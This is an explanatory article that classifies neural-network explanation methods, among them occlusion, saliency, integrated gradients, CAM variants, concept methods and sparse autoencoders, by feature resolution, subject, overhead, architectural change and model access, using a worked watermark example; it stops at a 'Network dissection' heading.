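# Classifying explanation methods for neural networks by feature resolution, subject, overhead, architectural change and model-agnosticism

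## What does an explanation method do, and what do the five axes ask?

An explanation method for a neural network relates something the network does to things a person can inspect, such as the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or a handful of training examples. Researchers build these methods because a trained network is a very large collection of numbers whose outputs come without reasons. The field is called explainable AI (XAI) or interpretability, and it has produced too many methods for anyone to try them all. The five axes classify methods by how fine their features are, what they explain, how much overhead they add, whether they require changes to the network's architecture, and how much access to the network they need.

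### Layers, passes and gradients

A deep neural network is a chain of layers. The first layer takes the input $x$, each later layer takes the output of the one before it, and the last layer gives the result. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, write this as $f(x) = f_L \circ \cdots \circ f_1(x)$. For an image classifier, the input is a grid of pixel values. VGG-16, a classifier used in many explanation experiments, takes 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in all.

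Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products, and puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations change with the input. The final layer of a classifier usually turns its numbers into one score per class. The scores add up to 1, so people read them as probabilities, such as 0.90 for "horse" and 0.04 for "cow".

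A forward pass runs an input through the network from the first layer to the last. A backward pass starts from a single number at the output end and works back layer by layer, calculating how much that number would change if each earlier number changed very slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient. During training, the number at the output end is the loss, a measure of how wrong the network was on labelled examples, and the gradient shows which way to adjust each weight. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained a classifier like this on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, which took around 12 days on one graphics card.

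Many explanation methods use the backward pass to compute the gradient of the "horse" score with respect to the pixels, without changing the weights. A large value at a pixel means that a small change there would move the score. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, point out that such a gradient explains what would make the picture more or less of a horse, but not what made it a horse.

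### Explanations, faithfulness and debugging

Montavon and colleagues define an explanation as the collection of human-interpretable features that contributed to a decision on a given example. Explanations are usually attributions, which score each input feature by its contribution to the output. Drawing these scores over an image produces a heatmap.

That definition covers local explanation, which concerns one prediction. Global explanation concerns the model's overall behaviour. One global technique, activation maximisation, searches for the input that maximises a class score. For the class "horse", it produces a sort of ideal horse. This image may reveal something odd about the class, but as Samek and colleagues note, it is of little use to someone who wants to know why the network classified a particular borderline photo as it did. Both techniques are post-hoc, meaning that they are applied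 after the network has been trained. The alternative is to design the network from the start so that its structure is readable.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for separating plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the network computes. If a heatmap outlines the horse in an image but the network's score depends on the grass, the heatmap is plausible but unfaithful. For someone looking for a fault, it is worse than no heatmap because they stop looking. The paper also argues for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Critics can nearly always find a counterexample to a method, so a yes-or-no standard would reject nearly every method.

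Faithfulness is hard to measure because there is no correct explanation to compare against, and an expert could write one only by already understanding how the network decides. Researchers therefore use indirect tests. In pixel-flipping, for example, they delete pixels in the order the explanation ranks them and measure how fast the score falls. A steep fall counts in the explanation's favour, but Samek and colleagues found that one method produced a steep early fall by selecting pixels whose removal sharply lowered the score even though the picture still looked almost intact to a person.

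Debugging a network means finding a fault and locating it in the data, the model or the use. For example, a batch of labels might be wrong, a layer might be badly chosen, or a sound classifier might be run on pictures from a camera unlike any in its training set. Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady (2024), in *iNNspector*, a paper on a visual debugging tool, also count repair as part of debugging. They observe that an error in a network, unlike one in ordinary software, often has no definite link to its source. Correct answers don't prove that a network has no fault, because it can exploit a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no real bearing on the task. If the test data contain the same pattern, the network's test accuracy will still look excellent.

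### Occlusion, step by step

Occlusion is one of the simplest explanation methods. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their classifier was responding to the object in a photo or to its surroundings, so they slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photo of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still in view.

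As a formula, in the notation of Samek and colleagues, the score of region $i$ is

$$R_i = f(x) - f(x \odot (1 - m_i)).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's score for the class of interest on the intact image. The mask $m_i$ is 1 at every pixel of region $i$ and 0 everywhere else. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so multiplying the image by $1 - m_i$ sets region $i$ to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. $R_i$ is the amount by which the score drops when region $i$ is removed. It is positive if the region supported the class and negative if the region counted against it.

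The method first runs the network on the whole photo and records the score. It then blacks out one region, runs the network again, and subtracts the new score from the original. It restores that region before blacking out the next, and repeats this for every region.

In an invented example, a classifier gives a photo of a horse a "horse" score of 0.90, and a developer hides the four quarters of the photo one at a time.

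| Hidden quarter | Contents | "Horse" score | $R_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | Sky and trees | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Top right | Head and neck of the horse | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Bottom left | Body and legs of the horse | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Bottom right | Grass and a photographer's watermark | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The animal occupies two quarters, and hiding either one barely changes the score. Hiding a patch of grass with some lettering on it removes two thirds of the score. This suggests that many horse photos in the training set came from one photographer, and that the model learned to detect the watermark. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) found similar behavior in a real image classifier. The explanation is not certain here, because the 0.60 is for the whole quarter, including the grass. The developer could test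 it by hiding only the lettering, or by pasting the lettering onto a photo of a car to see whether the "horse" score rises.

The four drops add up to 0.77 rather than 0.90 because each $R_i$ compares the full photo with a photo that lacks exactly one quarter, and no step tests what happens when two quarters are removed together. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares this scheme with related ones, including the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and averages a region's contribution over all combinations of the other regions. Of the schemes it compares on this point, only the Shapley value guarantees that the scores add up to a fixed total, the score with everything visible minus the score with everything hidden. That total need not be 0.90, because a blank image may get a small "horse" score of its own. Computing the Shapley values for four quarters takes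 16 runs of the network, and each additional region doubles that number. Occlusion takes five runs for the same four quarters.

The missing 0.13 does no harm in this example, but its cause can give a region a low occlusion score even when the region matters. Suppose the photographer had stamped the watermark in two corners. Hiding one would leave the other visible, so the score might hardly change, and both corners would get an $R_i$ near zero even though together they decide the answer.

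The removed region also has to be filled with something. The formula uses zeros, which for most images means black, while Zeiler and Fergus used grey. Either way, the network receives an image with a blank rectangle, which is probably unlike anything in its training data, and the rectangle itself may cause part of the drop. Some researchers blur the region instead, but Covert and colleagues note that a blurred mountain still looks like a mountain. Others use a generative model to fill in plausible content, which looks more natural but adds a second network with its own biases.

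### The five axes

Existing surveys already use these axes, mostly one or two at a time and under varying names. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) notes that there is no agreed taxonomy and uses two axes, local versus global and model-specific versus model-agnostic. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) separates explanations of a network's processing from explanations of its internal representations. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) offers a long checklist for describing a method, which includes close counterparts of all five axes.

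Feature resolution is how fine-grained a method's explanations are. An explanation may be given in terms of single pixels, image regions, concepts or internal features. Concepts are properties people can name, such as "striped", that correspond to a direction or a unit inside the network. Internal features are patterns of activation that may not have been named yet. Occlusion works with regions, and the user sets their size by choosing the mask. Samek and colleagues used patches of 32 by 32 pixels, moved 16 pixels at a time, and got heatmaps that showed roughly where the evidence was but not the detail. A debugger can use this axis to judge how precisely a method can locate a suspected cause. The quarter in the example contains the watermark and a lot of grass, whereas a finer map might trace the letters.

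The explanation subject is what the method explains, which may be one prediction, a class, a neuron or layer, a mechanism (the sequence of internal steps that produces some behaviour), or the effect of the training data. Occlusion in its usual form explains one prediction because of what $f$ stands for, but $f$ could stand for something else. Zeiler and Fergus also recorded the activity of a feature map, the grid of activations that a single filter produces, as the grey square moved. In one photo, the most active map responded to faces while the class score depended on the dog, so the two subjects gave different explanations of the same image. A debugger can use this axis to judge how widely a finding applies. For example, finding that the prediction for one horse photo depends on a watermark is no evidence about how many other horse photos have the same problem.

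Overhead covers the computation, training, data and human labour that an explanation needs beyond running the network. Occlusion needs no training or extra data, only one more forward pass for each region. That means four passes in the example, or 169 with 32-pixel patches moved 16 pixels at a time over a 224-pixel image. Somebody also has to look at the heatmap and recognise a watermark, and that labour is easy to leave out of the estimate. Someone debugging the network can use the overhead to judge whether there is time to check the whole dataset or just a few photos that already look wrong.

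Architectural change is any alteration to the network's structure, usually with retraining, that a method needs in order to work. Some methods, such as occlusion, need none. Others need a layer added or replaced, and some need a network designed for the purpose from the start. Someone debugging a network can use this axis to tell whether a method will explain the network that misbehaved or a retrained version, which may not have the same fault.

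The last axis is the access a method needs, which determines whether a debugger can run it. A model-agnostic method needs only the network's inputs and outputs, so it runs on any model that accepts queries. An architecture-specific method relies on particular layers or internal structure. Methods that need gradients but work on almost any differentiable network fall between the two. This axis is separate from architectural change, since a method that reads the activations of one particular type of layer is architecture-specific even if it changes no weights. Occlusion is model-agnostic. Samek and colleagues point out that it works on networks with no usable gradient, and on commercial ones that outsiders can reach only through an online server. It does need a numerical score from that server. If the server returned only the label "horse", the falls to 0.88, 0.85 and 0.80 would be invisible,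 and the fall to 0.30 would show only if another class then scored higher.

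## How fine are the features an explanation uses?

For a photo of 50,176 pixels, some methods give every pixel a score, occlusion with 32-pixel patches gives 169 scores, and other methods give only 49. Others explain the output in terms of concepts or internal features. A finer explanation can locate a fault more exactly, but it tends to be noisier and harder to read. Some faults, such as a reliance on colour, can't be located in the image at any resolution.

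### Pixels and their gradients

Gradient saliency scores every pixel with a single backward pass. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier, whose score for class $c$ is

$$S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c.$$

Here $I$ is the image written out as a list of pixel values, $w_c$ holds one weight per pixel, and $b_c$ is a constant. In a model like this, the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but very close to a particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient:

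$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

A colour image has three values per pixel, so Simonyan and colleagues make a saliency map by taking the largest of each pixel's three gradients, ignoring their signs. A bright pixel in the map may therefore count for or against the class.

In one test, saliency maps were used to locate objects. Because saliency may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, a colour-based segmentation method was used to extend the highlighted area to the rest. With five guesses per image, this procedure failed on 46.4% of the images in a 2013 competition. The winner failed on 29.9%, but it was trained on images with the objects' positions marked, while the saliency network was trained with only class labels. The maps therefore contain information about location, though the segmentation accounts for some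 of the result.

Saliency maps usually look speckled, partly because of how gradients behave in deep networks. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built a small network that maps one number to another, with 200 neurons per layer, and computed its gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. Neighbouring inputs had similar gradients when the network had one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the gradients resembled white noise, so the gradient at one input gave almost no information about the gradient at the next.

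Their explanation is based on counting paths. Each neuron outputs zero when its summed input is negative, and a typical input makes about half the neurons in each layer active. A second input also activates about half, but only half of those are active for the first input too. The gradient is a sum over the paths to the output that run entirely through active neurons. Each layer halves the share of active paths that the two inputs have in common, so after $L$ layers the correlation between their gradients is $1/2^L$. For ten layers that is about 0.001.

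Many modern networks have skip connections, which let a signal bypass a layer by adding the layer's input to its output. With skip connections and suitable rescaling, the correlation falls much more slowly, roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$. This analysis applies to untrained networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. But training doesn't seem to remove it. When Samek and colleagues fed a trained VGG-16 consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score itself. One remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients over many copies of the image, each with small random noise added.

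### Integrated gradients

Besides being noisy, a gradient can be zero for a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. Its gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, even though increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. The same can happen when a classifier is already certain of "horse", since small changes to the horse no longer change the score.

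Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input $x$ and adds up the gradients along the way. The score of feature $i$ is

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha,$$

where $F$ is the network's output and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example above, with the baseline at 0 and the input at 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is therefore one half. Multiplying it by the distance, 2, gives 1, which is the whole change in the output.

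The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness, which occlusion lacks. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, and the developer can check the approximation by comparing the total of the scores with $F(x) - F(x')$.

The scores depend on the baseline. Since the formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, any pixel that equals the baseline gets a score of zero. If the letters of the watermark in the horse photos were black, a black baseline would give them a score of zero even if the network depended on them, and the developer would have to try another baseline.

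Sundararajan and colleagues defended integrated gradients with axioms because, they argued, experiments can't separate the faults of an explanation method from those of the network or of the altered images. They claimed that it is the only method of its type that gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness from different sets of axioms.

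Axioms don't fully determine which attribution to prefer. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and inputs $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller input, while a method based on the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between them is somewhat subjective.

The best argument for such fine scores is that they have exposed faults in networks. In a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, Sundararajan and colleagues found that the word "charles" pushed the output towards yes/no. In a chemistry network, they found that several atoms in one molecule received identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms, which a single score for each half of the molecule would have hidden. They traced this to the architecture, which did not fully combine the information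 about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms, so all atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond contributed identically.

Fine-grained scores can also distinguish parts of a small object that a coarser map would merge. For example, in a retinal photograph, a network for grading diabetic eye disease gave positive scores to the edges of lesions and negative scores to their interiors.

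In ordinary photographs, though, the highest-scoring pixels may be a poor guide to the object. Integrated gradients had a misleadingly steep pixel-flipping curve. Its top pixels were the ones the network was most sensitive to, but they did not form a recognisable part of the dog in the picture.

### From feature maps to regions

Class activation mapping (CAM) uses larger units from inside the network. In a convolutional network, the feature maps usually shrink from layer to layer. CAM applies to networks in which the last feature maps go through global average pooling, which replaces each map with its average, and then through one linear layer. Converting a network to this form often requires retraining it.

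Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ the number of cells in a map, and $w^c_k$ the weight that connects map $k$ to class $c$. The class score, before the step that turns scores into probabilities, is

$$y_c = b_c + \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = b_c + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \underbrace{\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}}_{M^c_{ij}}.$$

The second form only reorders the sums, but it gives every cell its own contribution $M^c_{ij}$. These contributions form the heatmap, and their average equals the class score minus the constant $b_c$.

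Suppose a network has two feature maps, each with four cells that correspond to the quarters of the horse photo. The first map has an activation of 4 at the top right, where the head is, and the second has 6 at the bottom right, where the watermark is. All other activations are zero. If the "horse" weights are 0.5 for the first map and 1.5 for the second, the head's cell contributes 2 and the watermark's cell 9. The contributions average 2.75 over the four cells, which is the same value the network computes by averaging each map first and then applying the weights.

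Grad-CAM removes the need for that particular ending. It replaces the weight $w^c_k$ with the average gradient of the class score over map $k$:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The ReLU keeps only the cells that support the class. In a network that ends in global average pooling, each gradient equals $w^c_k / Z$, so Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM up to a constant factor, with the negative cells set to zero. In other networks, Grad-CAM is an approximation. Its gradients are probably less noisy than pixel gradients, because they pass through only the last few layers and Grad-CAM averages them over a whole map.

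Heatmaps made from a network's last feature maps are coarse. For a 224 by 224 photo, the last feature maps of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, measure 7 by 7, which gives 49 cells with centres 224 / 7 = 32 pixels apart. Software enlarges this grid to the photo's 50,176 pixels, usually by bilinear interpolation, which fills each new pixel with a weighted average of the nearest cells. The heatmap looks smooth but still contains only 49 measurements. If a watermark is 10 pixels high, enlarging the grid can't show whether the network responded to the lettering or to the grass just above it. Each cell also draws on an area of the photo much wider than 32 pixels, because earlier layers combine overlapping regions, so the cell's position only roughly indicates which part of the photo affected it.

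A regional map can show a developer that a classifier depends on a corner of the photo with no animal in it, but not which property of that region mattered. If the hottest cell lies over a horse's flank, the network may have used the brown colour, the texture of the coat or the outline of the belly. A classifier that relies on brown will fail on white horses, yet its heatmap on brown ones looks like that of a sound classifier. To tell the two classifiers apart, the developer has to change one property at a time, for example by recolouring the horse.

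Superpixels are groups of neighbouring pixels that look alike. A segmentation algorithm finds the groups, and a method such as LIME then scores each one as a unit. A superpixel might fit the lettering closely where a square cell would include grass. But the algorithm doesn't use the network to draw the borders, so it may merge two things that affect the network's output differently.

Another approach is to use the data to choose the resolution. Lee, Sood and Craven (2019), in *Understanding Learned Models by Identifying Important Features at the Right Resolution*, examine groups of features as well as single ones and use statistical tests to find the level at which importance can be established. Their method, which they tried on biomedical models, measures importance across a whole dataset, so it doesn't produce a heatmap for a single input.

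### DD-CAM

Grad-CAM adds up every feature map, including many that the prediction doesn't need. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) keeps only a small set that is enough to preserve the predicted class. Its search comes from delta debugging, which programmers use to shrink a crashing input to a small part that still crashes the program.

The procedure splits the feature maps into two groups and sets one group to zero. If the predicted class stays the same, it discards that group and starts again with the rest. If it can't discard either group, it splits the maps into smaller groups, down to single maps if necessary. With eight maps of which only 2 and 4 are needed, it discards maps 5 to 8 together, then map 1, then map 3. It stops when removing any one of the remaining maps would change the prediction. The remaining set is called 1-minimal, though a smaller set that gives the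 same prediction may exist. The method then weights each remaining map by how much the class score drops without it, adds the weighted maps together and enlarges the result.

For networks in which each map contributes independently to the score, Khadka and colleagues use a shortcut that tests each map only once. They state that the result is still 1-minimal, which doesn't seem to hold in general. Suppose three maps contribute +2, +3 and −4 to the predicted class's lead over its only rival, giving a lead of 1. Removing either the first or the second map would reverse the prediction, so the shortcut keeps both. It then discards the third, which raises the lead to 5. The first map could now be removed without changing the prediction, but the shortcut doesn't test it again.

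Khadka and colleagues compared DD-CAM with seven related methods on 2,000 photos and eight networks. They grouped the networks into three types and scored the methods on each type using six measures of faithfulness and simplicity. DD-CAM came first in 15 of the 18 comparisons. Some margins were tiny, such as 0.3120 against 0.3113, but others were large, especially for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between all of them. When shown only the highlighted parts of an image, these networks lost 0.08 of their confidence with DD-CAM and 0.79 with Grad-CAM.

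They also compared heatmaps for 1,000 chest X-rays with boxes that radiologists had drawn around the disease.

| Method | Overlap with the box (IoU) | Share of highlighted area inside the box | Share of the box highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DD-CAM | 0.263 | 0.307 | 0.692 |
| Recipro-CAM (best rival) | 0.181 | 0.251 | 0.568 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.060 | 0.088 | 0.204 |

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the highlighted region and the box, divided by the total area they cover together. DD-CAM did much better than its rivals, but about 70% of the area it highlighted still lay outside the box. Khadka and colleagues acknowledge that enlarging the maps can make them less spatially precise. For a convolutional network, DD-CAM chooses among feature maps but doesn't make their grid any finer.

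The boxes also mark where a radiologist would look, but a faulty network may rely on other parts of the image. If a network relied on a hospital's marker in the corner of the film, a faithful heatmap would highlight the marker and score badly on this test. Sundararajan and colleagues raise the same objection to human-drawn boxes, using a butterfly photo in which the leaf under the insect contributed to the prediction.

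### Does file size measure how readable a heatmap is?

Samek and colleagues suggest measuring a heatmap's interpretability by the size of its image file. They saved heatmaps from three methods as JPEG files with the same settings and averaged the file sizes. One of the methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the neurons of each layer.

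| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 698 | 694 |
| LRP | 1,828 | 2,928 |
| Integrated gradients | 5,795 | 5,978 |

By this measure, occlusion is the most interpretable method. A heatmap from integrated gradients takes about eight times as many bytes as one from occlusion, and Samek and colleagues call it overwhelming because every pixel contains information.

A larger file usually means a more detailed heatmap, because JPEG compression uses fewer bytes for smooth areas than for speckle. But a smaller file doesn't necessarily mean a more interpretable heatmap. A blank heatmap would produce the smallest file and explain nothing. A thin outline of the watermark's letters would probably take more bytes than a vague blob over the same corner, and a developer would learn more from the outline.

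File size also depends on choices unrelated to the reader. Larger occlusion patches, moved in larger steps, would shrink the file further but hide more of the evidence. The LRP files are 60% larger for ResNet-50 than for VGG-16, although the method and the type of picture are the same. ResNet-50 may spread its evidence more widely, and if so, the larger file accurately reflects a more complicated network.

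Samek and colleagues also describe a better test, which is to measure how much an explanation improves people's performance at a task. They note that such studies are hard to set up. For debugging, the task could be to find a fault that the researchers planted. File size can't replace this test because it would rank the heatmaps in the same order whether or not anyone found the fault.

### Concepts

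Regional maps leave open which property mattered, and concept methods address that question. In *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, Mutahar and Miller (2022) use the example of a police car. People find it more meaningful to hear that the wheels and the police logo supported the prediction than to see a map of edges and surfaces.

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, checks whether a class depends on a concept the user chooses. To test whether "striped" matters to "zebra", the user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures and runs both through the network up to a chosen layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. The direction it learns, from random towards striped, is the concept activation vector $v$.

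For each zebra photo $x$, TCAV computes the directional derivative

$$S(x) = \nabla h_c(a(x)) \cdot v,$$

where $a(x)$ is the activations at the chosen layer and $h_c$ is the rest of the network, which turns them into the score for class $c$. A positive $S(x)$ means that a small step in the "striped" direction would raise the "zebra" score. The final result is the share of zebra photos for which this is so. If it is true of 80 out of 100, the score is 0.8.

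With the horse classifier, the developer could collect examples of brown surfaces, hair and horse silhouettes, and test each concept. A high score for "brown" and a low one for "silhouette" would suggest a fault that Grad-CAM can't show. The developer would still need to check the result, because if most of the brown examples were also hairy, the vector would mix colour with texture. The score also counts only the sign of each derivative, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every photo gets the maximum score.

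Mutahar and Miller's main objection is that a person has to supply the concepts. A developer who has never thought of watermarks won't test for them. Concept Recursive Activation Factorization (CRAFT) avoids this by extracting concepts from the activations. It arranges activations from many image pieces in a matrix $A$, with one row per piece, and looks for two smaller matrices with no negative entries whose product is close to it:

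$$A \approx U W.$$

Each row of $W$ is a concept, written as a pattern of activations, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of every concept in one image piece. Since no entry of $U$ or $W$ can be negative, the method builds each piece by adding concepts, and the concepts tend to resemble parts. If a concept seems to mix several things, CRAFT breaks it into sub-concepts. It ranks the concepts by Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the output comes from varying each concept. A person still has to look at the pieces with the highest amounts of a concept and decide what they have in common.

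Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, compared CRAFT with Grad-CAM as networks learned. They trained three architectures (VGG16, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, from oldest to most modern) on several image sets. Each set had 80 classes and 104,000 training images. For three of these sets, they took each architecture at ten stages of training, giving 90 models with accuracies from about 10% to 80%.

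For ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, removing the concepts that CRAFT ranked highest did more damage as accuracy rose, which suggests that its explanations became more faithful. VGG16 showed no meaningful improvement. A different measure, the correlation between importance scores and changes in the output, showed no consistent trend for either method.

Other results went the opposite way. One test replaces the network's weights with random ones and checks whether the explanation changes, as it should if it depends on what the network has learned. CRAFT did worse on this test as ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny became more accurate. Grad-CAM's explanations of VGG16 and ResNet50 became more sensitive to small changes in the image as training went on. These results contradict the claim in the paper's introduction that explanations of the more complex networks improved on both measures.

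CRAFT's heatmaps were much more stable than Grad-CAM's. Göller and colleagues attribute this to heavy smoothing, since CRAFT averages over space and combines several concept maps. The stability therefore comes partly from coarseness. CRAFT's explanations also scored as complex at every stage of training because they used many concepts. Even if each concept is easier to understand than a pixel, an explanation that uses many of them may be tiring to read.

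Human studies provide less evidence for concept-based explanations than the enthusiasm for them suggests. Mutahar and Miller tested their own method, TreeICE, which arranges extracted concepts in a decision tree, and found that people understood it better than its predecessor, ICE. Both methods use concepts, so the experiment shows the value of the tree but does not compare concepts with pixels.

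### Internal features

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns a large dictionary of patterns and rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few of them. Unlike concept methods, which are meant to describe activations in terms people already have, it doesn't require these patterns to match existing concepts. Researchers use sparse autoencoders mostly on language models, where single neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, called superposition, is that networks represent more features than they have neurons by using a combination of neurons for each feature.

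Given activations $h$ from one place in the model, the encoder computes

$$f(h) = \sigma(W_{enc}\, h + b_{enc}),$$

where $W_{enc}$ and $b_{enc}$ are learned and $\sigma$ sets every value below a threshold to zero. The vector $f(h)$ is usually longer than $h$, but nearly all of its entries are zero. A decoder then turns it back into an approximation $h'$ of the original activations. Training rewards a close reconstruction from few active entries, and each entry is one feature.

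In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoder features with neurons as units for studying how language models recall facts. They used two versions of Google's Gemma-2 model and existing sparse autoencoders for them. They tested whether units mattered by setting them to zero and measuring the relative fall in the probability of the correct answer. Removing the selected features cut the probability by about 85%, roughly 1.9 times the effect of removing the selected neurons. Removing only the most active feature cut it by about 60%, three times as much as removing a single neuron.

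They also asked another language model, GPT-4o mini, to predict when each unit would be active, and correlated its predictions with the real activations. The correlation was about 0.6 for features, four times as high as for neurons. In a further test, they varied the share of certain types of facts in the input from 0% to 100%. The features associated with those facts became more active as the share rose, while the neurons were active even when none of the facts was present.

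The comparison of effects is uneven. The features with the 85% effect came from the residual stream, the running total that carries information from all earlier layers, so removing any unit there might do more damage. Features from the same part of the model as the neurons had a somewhat smaller effect, though still well above that of the neurons. To remove a feature, Chen and colleagues also had to replace the real activations with the decoder's approximation. Errors in that approximation, which isn't needed for removing neurons, could account for some of the measured effect. A high interpretability score shows that another model can predict a feature's activity, but not that the feature helps a person find a fault.

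Fine-grained features help with debugging because the developer doesn't have to guess the fault in advance. If a model's wrong answers about one person all activate a feature that otherwise responds to a different person with the same name, this suggests that the model is confusing the two. A heatmap over the words wouldn't reveal the confusion, because it would mark the name in both cases. The developer would still have to remove or change the feature to see whether the answers improve, because a feature can be active without causing the error.

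The size of the dictionary affects how fine these features are. Chen and colleagues tried dictionaries with 9,216 features and with two, four and eight times as many, and report that larger ones divide features into finer ones within the same clusters. They settled on 36,864 features, and take the similar patterns across sizes as a sign that the choice matters little. Part of their evidence is that active features fall in similar positions in each dictionary, which is weak support if the order of the features is arbitrary. For a developer, the choice could determine whether "photographer's watermark" is its own feature or part of a broader one for any lettering.

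## What is being explained?

*Explaining Explanations* divides methods for deep networks into those that explain a network's processing and those that explain its representations. Explaining the processing means showing why a particular input led to a particular output. The survey compares this to explaining a program's execution trace, the record of the steps the program took on one run. Explaining the representations means showing what information the network contains, which is more like describing a program's data structures.

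A ResNet performs about 10 billion operations to classify one image, so an explanation of its processing has to leave out nearly all of them. Heatmaps reduce them to one score per pixel or region. Explanations of representations describe what a layer, a single unit (a neuron or feature map) or a direction that combines several units responds to. TCAV explains some of both processing and representations, since its concept vector describes a representation and its score measures how that vector affects the output.

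Training data fits neither category, because a trace and a data structure both belong to the finished program, while training data is closer to the program's revision history.

The horse classifier that relies on a photographer's watermark shows why an explanation's subject matters. Occlusion explained one of its predictions by showing that hiding the quarter of the photo with the watermark cut the "horse" score from 0.90 to 0.30. The developer now knows that the watermark affected this prediction, but not which part of the network detects watermarks, how that part changes the score, or which training images caused the problem. Answering each of these questions requires a method with a different subject.

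### Activation maximisation

To explain a class rather than a photo, activation maximisation searches for the input with the highest class score:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x).$$

The search starts from an arbitrary image, such as a plain grey one. The program computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats this many times. The final image is a prototype of the class.

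Without restriction, the search can end at an image unlike any photograph. A simple remedy is to penalise large pixel values by maximising $\log p(c \mid x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$, where $p(c \mid x)$ is the network's probability for class $c$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Montavon and colleagues note that this produces mostly grey images with a few edges and patches of colour. Another remedy is to maximise $\log p(c \mid x) + \log p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is a separate model's estimate of how probable the image is. By Bayes' rule, $p(c \mid x)\,p(x)$ is proportional to $p(x \mid c)$, so the target becomes the most probable image of the class.

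The more natural image isn't always more useful for debugging. When Montavon and colleagues made prototypes of handwritten digits in three ways, the network classified all of them with full certainty, but only those made with a second model looked realistic. They warn that a second model that fits its own data too closely can hide faults in the classifier. For example, a second model trained only on clean photos of horses would push the search towards a clean horse even if the classifier gave a higher score to one with lettering.

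A single prototype can also miss part of a class. Either the animal or the watermark can produce a high score from the horse classifier, and the search may find only one of them. Montavon and colleagues cite work that makes several prototypes per class for this reason.

The search can also start from a real photo and stay close to it. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) makes small changes to a photo until the network assigns it to a chosen class. When the chosen class was "granny smith", a type of apple, the changes included text. The researchers then checked the training images by hand and found watermarks on 90 of the 1,300 photos of that class, 53 of them from the agency iStockphoto. Changes towards "white shark" added a grid, and many training photos of white sharks showed the bars of a diver's cage.

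### Network dissection

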